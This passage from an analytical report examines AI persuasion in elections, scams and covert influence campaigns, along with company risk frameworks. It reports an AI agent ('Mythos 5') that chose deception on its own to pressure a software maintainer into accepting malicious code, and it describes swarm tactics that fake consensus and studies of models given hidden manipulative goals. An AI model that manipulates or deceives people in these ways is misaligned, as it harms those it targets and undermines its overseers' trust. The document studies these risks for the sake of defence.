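Newer models may have made the comparison more favourable to AI. Chen and colleagues tested later models and found that chatbots shifted opinion on the immigration policy 50% more than campaign videos did. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. If advantages of this size lasted for a month, they would reduce the chatbot's cost by between a third and just over a half.

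Chen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, the same rate as in Wisconsin. At 5 points per conversation, the offer would persuade about 440 of every million people who see it. The YouTube ad would persuade 500 per million, even with its effect cut to 1% of its original size. Prolific is the cheapest source of conversations, but its roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would yield only about 5,500 votes if all of them took part.

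### Why sceptics expect little

Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments and that persuasion is now cheap, at least in theory. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit good uses of AI persuasion too, such as helping people quit smoking.

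In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon added that people are generally sceptical of political messages and that AI gives those who spread misinformation only a limited advantage. In *Don’t Panic Yet*, he and Sacha Altay examined the elections of 2023 and 2024 and found that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI. Those elections took place before AI could beat expert persuaders, so they are better evidence that mass persuasion is hard than that current models are weak at it.

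The engagement figures support Simon's first point. His second is less certain, because the AI's effect in the experiments was often largest among people who disagreed with the AI. Tadepalli replies that people willing to discuss an issue with a stranger for pay may not hold their views very strongly. People with strong views may never start the conversation.

Linch takes the same weak results as evidence that AI is less persuasive than the median professional. Linch and Simon disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch's broad definition includes attracting attention, which Simon treats as an obstacle that any persuader faces. On either definition, a low response rate shows that AI is worse than a professional only if a professional would have got more replies from the same list. The Wisconsin figures don't include that comparison, and people ignore texts from human volunteers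 too.

Tadepalli goes furthest, saying flatly that laboratory persuasion does not translate into real persuasion. According to his post, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms and acknowledged that the ads were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the ads had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

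This argument counts against the most alarming forecasts, because an AI that could talk millions of people into changing sides would be hard to reconcile with those results. But the failure of AI-generated ads reveals little about conversations, where AI has its advantage. Ads that changed minds in September would also have affected the October polls, so the change would not appear as a polling error. The expected effects are too small to appear in polling errors anyway. At 2% engagement, a chatbot campaign would shift support by about 0.1 percentage points after five weeks, one-fortieth of the error Tadepalli describes.

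Tadepalli cares about the result because he wants to know whether AI, which has improved quickly at tasks that are easy to check, will also improve at "fuzzy" ones such as research. He regards persuasion as a rare fuzzy task where experiments can be compared with reality. The comparison would be more informative if the conversations that worked in the laboratory had failed to persuade people outside it. So far, most of the drop in effect outside the laboratory comes from people ignoring the invitation to talk, which has little bearing on how well AI does fuzzy work when someone asks for it.

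### Covert accounts

Secret campaigns might succeed where open ones fail, since their operators can pose as ordinary people and needn't follow disclosure rules. The security researcher Olejnik argues that low cost, automation and consistent invented personas let influence campaigns run continuously and adapt as they go, which previously only well-funded states could manage. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* also notes that a bot can work in any language at any hour. Both arguments are about what AI makes possible and don't show that such campaigns have worked.

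OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on groups in countries such as Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for covert influence. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding. A watchdog, the Midas Project, also found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts they had much effect, because few people change their minds over one line from an account they have never heard of.

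The first report predates AI that could outperform expert persuaders. A company can also detect misuse only of its own models, so OpenAI cannot detect a group that runs an open model on its own computers. The operations that investigators catch are probably clumsier than average. The Zurich researchers' successful accounts on Reddit went unnoticed for months.

However, those accounts posted where people had asked for counterarguments, so they had an attentive audience from the start, which most covert accounts lack. Reaching a very large audience also gives more people a chance to notice something odd. Covert accounts therefore seem more likely to succeed undetected in a few online communities than across a whole country.

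### When voters start the conversation

Many people already give chatbots their attention, which is the strongest reply to the sceptics. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading services had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. According to NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026), about half of American adults said by October 2026 that they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

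One of these users, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Any text-message campaign would want that much attention from a voter, but Johnson chose the topics himself, and ChatGPT replied at one point that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. The 50% row in the table describes what might happen if a chatbot people already used started arguing for one side. A campaign can't make that happen by buying more texts, because the companies that run the chatbots control how the chatbots behave.

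Campaigns can try to influence the sources that chatbots draw on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race was missing from chatbot answers. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that it would list the race. Jordan Haines, whose team at the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built a tool to track chatbot answers, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over them. The transit candidate's example shows that a candidate can become visible to a chatbot, which is much easier than getting it to recommend him.

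Chatbots can also affect an election without persuading anyone, by giving voters wrong information about how to vote. Researchers for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, put real voters' questions to seven AI services. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of the tests used its developer interface, where certain safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results.

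A voter who misses the deadline can't vote, whatever he believes, so a wrong date may affect the vote more than a long argument does. But the study counted wrong answers, not lost votes, and many people will check a deadline elsewhere. The errors will also largely cancel out in the result unless they affect one party's voters more than the other's.

Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who studies how AI affects people, worries about a more subtle influence. He told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports the way the user already leans, so that people become more confident without learning much. If this happens on both sides, it could leave the vote totals unchanged while making each side harder to persuade.

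Regular use also raises the possibility that effects build up. As a rough guide, suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds d points, and that a fraction q of the total survives to the next month. The total after each conversation then approaches a limit:

limit = d / (1 − q)

Chen and colleagues' figures of 13 points at first and 5 about a month later give a q of about 0.38 and a limit of 21 points. Repetition would increase the effect by about 60%, which is useful to a campaign but not overwhelming. The true limit could be lower, because a second conversation repeats some of the first. It could also be much higher, because 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months in the contests with experts, whereas losing 62% every month would leave less than 1% after five. If part of each change is nearly permanent, small gains could add up over years. Chen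 and colleagues also expect people to find chatbots more persuasive as they come to trust them.

### How a campaign could find out

Texting a random half of the list and comparing how the two halves voted would almost certainly fail to detect the chatbot's effect. In Wisconsin, a 0.9% response rate and a 5-point effect on the people who responded would make a difference of about 0.045 percentage points between the halves. With 550,000 people in each half, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 0.19 points in either direction, even if the campaign knew how everyone had voted. A trial would need nearly 40 million people to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The Wisconsin trial would therefore probably show no measurable effect, whether or not the chatbot could persuade the people who talked to it.

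A better trial would randomise people after they reply. Half of the 10,000 respondents would talk to the persuasive chatbot, and the other half to one that gave only neutral information, such as polling hours. The expected difference would then be the full 5 points, with a margin of error of about 2. Because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to ask people how they voted. Even if only a fifth answered, the margin would be about 4.4 points, just small enough to detect the effect.

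This trial would also help settle the disagreement between Simon and Linch. The campaign's records would show how many people ignored the chatbot, and the comparison would show whether it persuaded the rest.

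## How strong execution and persuasion shape manipulation

AI's uneven strengths make some kinds of manipulation much easier than others. Four kinds draw on quite different abilities: arguing one-to-one with huge numbers of people, building long relationships to exploit them, running covert campaigns with groups of agents, and inventing new narratives or ideologies.

### Arguing with huge numbers of people

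To argue individually with large numbers of people, an AI only needs to answer each person immediately with many relevant claims, which it already does well in experiments. Each conversation lasts minutes, so it takes little planning, and familiar arguments are enough. The argument becomes manipulation if the claims are false or the chatbot hides its goal.

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier fund, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told another not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

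In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight such tactics, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two was not significant. The instructions did help on some other topics, such as supplements, where the model told to manipulate got more people to switch their preference. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds.

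Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from British and American participants, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

The main limit on this kind of manipulation is getting voters' attention, since only about 1% of them have answered campaign chatbots. There is strong evidence that a single conversation changes minds, but only weak evidence that a whole campaign of them does.

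### Relationships built for exploitation

A romance scam or false friendship depends more on patience than on argument. An AI agent has to play one invented character for weeks, remember what the other person has told it and choose the right moment to ask for something. Most of this is execution, and the agent can do it with many people at once.

The staffing of existing scams suggests how much labor AI could replace. In the operation of about 300 people described earlier, 87% only made contact and built trust, which left about 39 people for everything else. If AI took over contact and trust-building, and all 300 people could do the remaining work, the gang could handle nearly eight times as many victims. But gangs reserve the final step, getting the money, for their most skilled members. A shortage of these people would probably limit growth long before the gang reached that scale, unless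 AI could do their job too.

The best evidence is the texting trial, which suggests that a model can win trust over seven days. But people lose nothing by installing a harmless app, and researchers can't ethically test how many would hand over their savings. The DeepMind researchers limited their study to minor harms for the same reason. Better evidence will probably have to come from victims and the police.

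### Covert campaigns run by agents

Groups of AI agents could in principle run a covert campaign from start to finish. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, January 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message on a fixed schedule. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) compares a swarm to a "coordinated social organism" rather than a megaphone.

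Most of the work would be execution. The agents would map who follows whom on a social network, find communities that seem receptive, join them under suitable identities, try different messages and repeat whatever got a response. A swarm can persuade people by faking agreement, so the agents would not need a brilliant argument.

A calculation shows why this can work on sensible people. Suppose ten strangers independently answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and each stranger is right 60% of the time. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one person controls all ten accounts, their agreement is no more evidence than that person's opinion, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and it is no evidence at all if the person doesn't care about the truth. A reader who believes the accounts belong to ten people will be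 far too confident, even though the rest of her reasoning is sound.

Earlier campaigns give some reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinions and turnout might miss. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of human labour that limited such operations. But posting more may not help a campaign reach beyond such a narrow audience.

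A campaign could also write for AI models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into the models' training data. If this works, chatbots will repeat the network's claims to people who have never visited its websites.

The evidence for swarms mostly shows the abilities they would need separately, not together. The Zurich researchers' accounts passed as people on Reddit for months, and OpenAI's agents divided up an attack largely without orders. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, cautions that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. OpenAI's agents also wasted days because they were wrong about how their test was scored. Agents trying to change public opinion would get even vaguer feedback, so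 they could easily make a similar mistake.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for accounts that are too closely coordinated to be independent, which doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. This gets harder as agents learn to vary their style and timing, and real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Exposing a campaign may not defeat it, since people who learn that a forum is full of fake members could start to distrust the real ones. The article also recommends ways for people to prove they are human while staying anonymous, and measures that make fake engagement less profitable. Both make a swarm harder to run, even when detection is imperfect.

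### New narratives and ideologies

Inventing an ideology takes insight as well as persuasion. The inventor has to find an idea that explains people's troubles in a new way and gives them a reason to join other believers. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include discovering new ideologies and religions, but the experiments Linch reviews test arguments for existing positions, so they offer almost no direct evidence that AI can invent a movement people would follow.

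The indirect evidence is mixed. Models have found new ideas in mathematics, but they also give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and research communities rated the models' most unusual proposals poorly. Unlike a mathematical idea, which can succeed as soon as somebody checks the proof, an ideology succeeds only if people still organise their lives around it years later.

Trial and error might partly replace insight. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could run millions of small tests and spread the messages that do best. But the benefit of testing more messages shrinks quickly, as it did with the reward model's candidate replies. On the same bell-curve assumption, the best of a million messages would be only about three times as far above the average as the best of 12, and the gain would be smaller if the messages resembled one another. The tests would also select for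 what people click on or share today, which may not predict well what they will still believe next year.

A lack of insight in AI gives little protection, however, because people can supply the ideas, and they have invented many harmful ideologies without AI. An extremist group with a founder and a doctrine could use AI to argue with recruits, translate its material and keep in touch with members. These tasks are closer to AI's present strengths than inventing a doctrine is.

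### Three explanations of AI's strengths

How long these differences last depends on why AI is better at some tasks than others. Three explanations fit much of the evidence but lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen in persuasion | Manipulation to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large volume of information is enough to persuade | AI loses its lead when it can't say more than a person | Long text conversations, more than calls or short messages | Coached debaters matched an AI that made more claims than they did |
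| AI improves first where success is cheap to check | Survey answers change before lasting behaviour does | Fraud and sales before politics | Models have become good at designing political studies, which have no quick check |
| The gap in insight is closing | AI's present weaknesses are temporary | New narratives, in time | Models still do worse than people at choosing research questions |

The volume explanation, that AI persuades by making more claims, accounts well for AI's lead in text conversations, which disappeared when researchers limited the AI's speed and message length. It also fits DeepMind's finding that extra manipulative tactics made no clear difference on policy questions. If the explanation is right, checking facts will protect people better than teaching them to spot emotional tricks. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model made chatbots considerably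 more persuasive while adding only about one claim per conversation.

How easily work can be checked explains a wider range of results, including why agents do better at software than at freelance design. Feedback on persuasion is hard to collect. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* points out that experiments with people cost a lot and raise ethical problems, while simulated people are unrealistic. An attempt at persuasion that seems to fail may also leave someone with doubts that don't show up in a survey.

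Some manipulators get much better feedback than researchers do, and criminals can experiment on victims without ethics review. A scammer knows whether the victim paid, and a shop records every sale, but a campaign never sees how an individual voted. This explanation predicts that AI will improve at taking people's money sooner than at changing their votes.

In 2026, models solved open mathematical problems and made rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This strongly supports the closing-gap explanation, but the easy-checking explanation also predicts it, because games and proofs both give a clear signal of success. The two explanations differ on tasks without such a signal, such as choosing a question worth years of work. Models have improved less clearly on these tasks, which slightly favours easy checking for now. If models catch up there too, rules that assume AI can't invent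 a persuasive new doctrine will soon be out of date.

### Who might gain

Organisations that already have an audience are best placed to use AI persuasion. A party with a million phone numbers or a shop with regular customers can put a chatbot in front of those people immediately. Schroeder and colleagues write that private firms already sell manipulation cheaply, from fake popularity to full influence campaigns. They note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so the people who could restrict these tools may want to keep using them. Opponents who refuse to lie or impersonate anyone can't simply respond with their own swarm of AI-run fake accounts.

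Small groups gain because a chatbot costs far less per conversation than a human persuader. But an unknown group still has to get people to reply, so it will probably gain most where it needs to reach only a few people, such as the members of one forum, the voters in a local election or the maintainer of an important piece of software.

The companies that build chatbots already have users and control what the models say. They can make a chatbot more persuasive without outsiders knowing how, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A company that wanted to favour a product or a candidate could make a change of similar size across millions of conversations, including those with people who have confided in its chatbot for months. Other companies' chatbots would offer some protection because users could compare answers, but most people don't put the same question to two chatbots.

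An AI system might also manipulate people for purposes of its own. The Mythos 5 agent that pressured a software maintainer chose deception by itself while pursuing the task AISI had set. This shows that a model can choose manipulation as a means, but not that it has a lasting aim its developers did not intend. A system with such an aim could use persuasion to get access, money or people to act for it. The agent's clumsy campaign nearly got malicious code accepted without any of these.

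In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasive AI as a separate threat, an example of how hard alignment is, or simply one influence on how the world develops. She suspected the larger danger might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense. Even if systems did exactly what their users asked, a society that wasn't wise enough to handle powerful persuasion could still end up with badly distorted beliefs.

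### How institutions classify the risk

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI originally tracked four: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, cut the list to three and left out persuasion.

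The new version of OpenAI's risk framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion most likely fails the last condition, since its harm is usually slow and people can change their minds back. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

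iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion risks before release but would monitor for manipulation afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this change, because laboratory results have not predicted well what happens in real campaigns. But monitoring works only on misuse that the company can recognise, and a romance scam can look like a friendly chat.

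Critics objected mainly to how completely OpenAI had dropped persuasion. It isn't on OpenAI's list of research categories either, which covers capabilities that don't yet meet its conditions, such as deliberately underperforming on tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called this the change he was "definitely not okay with". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

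Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is so new. Version 3.1 dates from April, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest in late July.

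The company recommends protecting a model that crosses this threshold against theft, but not with measures that would greatly slow innovation. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself. OpenAI probably stopped tracking persuasion for a similar reason, so the two companies may disagree less about the danger than their lists suggest.

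Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 participants in which the company applied the threshold. The study compared people who chatted with the model with people who read arguments on cards. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective, and its results were far below the level that would trigger closer review.

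This test covers little beyond the first kind of manipulation. Each participant had only one conversation, so the test doesn't measure what a chatbot could do over months. It also compared talking to a chatbot with reading cards, which is a much weaker comparison than talking to an expert persuader. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says the company will next study agents, audio, video and images.

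The threshold has similar gaps. It concerns conversations between a person and a model, so it fits poorly with a swarm, whose target may only read what dozens of accounts say to one another. It also covers only misuse by people, and a separate threshold for stealth would apply if a model deceived its own operators. Version 3.1 introduced lower warning levels for some other dangers, including biological weapons, but none for manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

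Some other bodies treat manipulation as a serious risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven risk areas. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence written for governments, discusses manipulation as a form of malicious use but sets no threshold for companies to apply.

The European Union defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes much the same approach. A definition based on harm has the advantage of excluding ordinary advertising, even when it is a little manipulative.

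The DeepMind researchers prefer to count attempts at manipulation as well as successes. They argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their ability to decide for themselves, whether or not it succeeds. Also, before releasing a model, developers can measure how it behaves but can only estimate what harm it will do. The European approach could also miss small harms spread across many people, since a chatbot that cost each of ten million people a few pounds might not significantly harm any of them.
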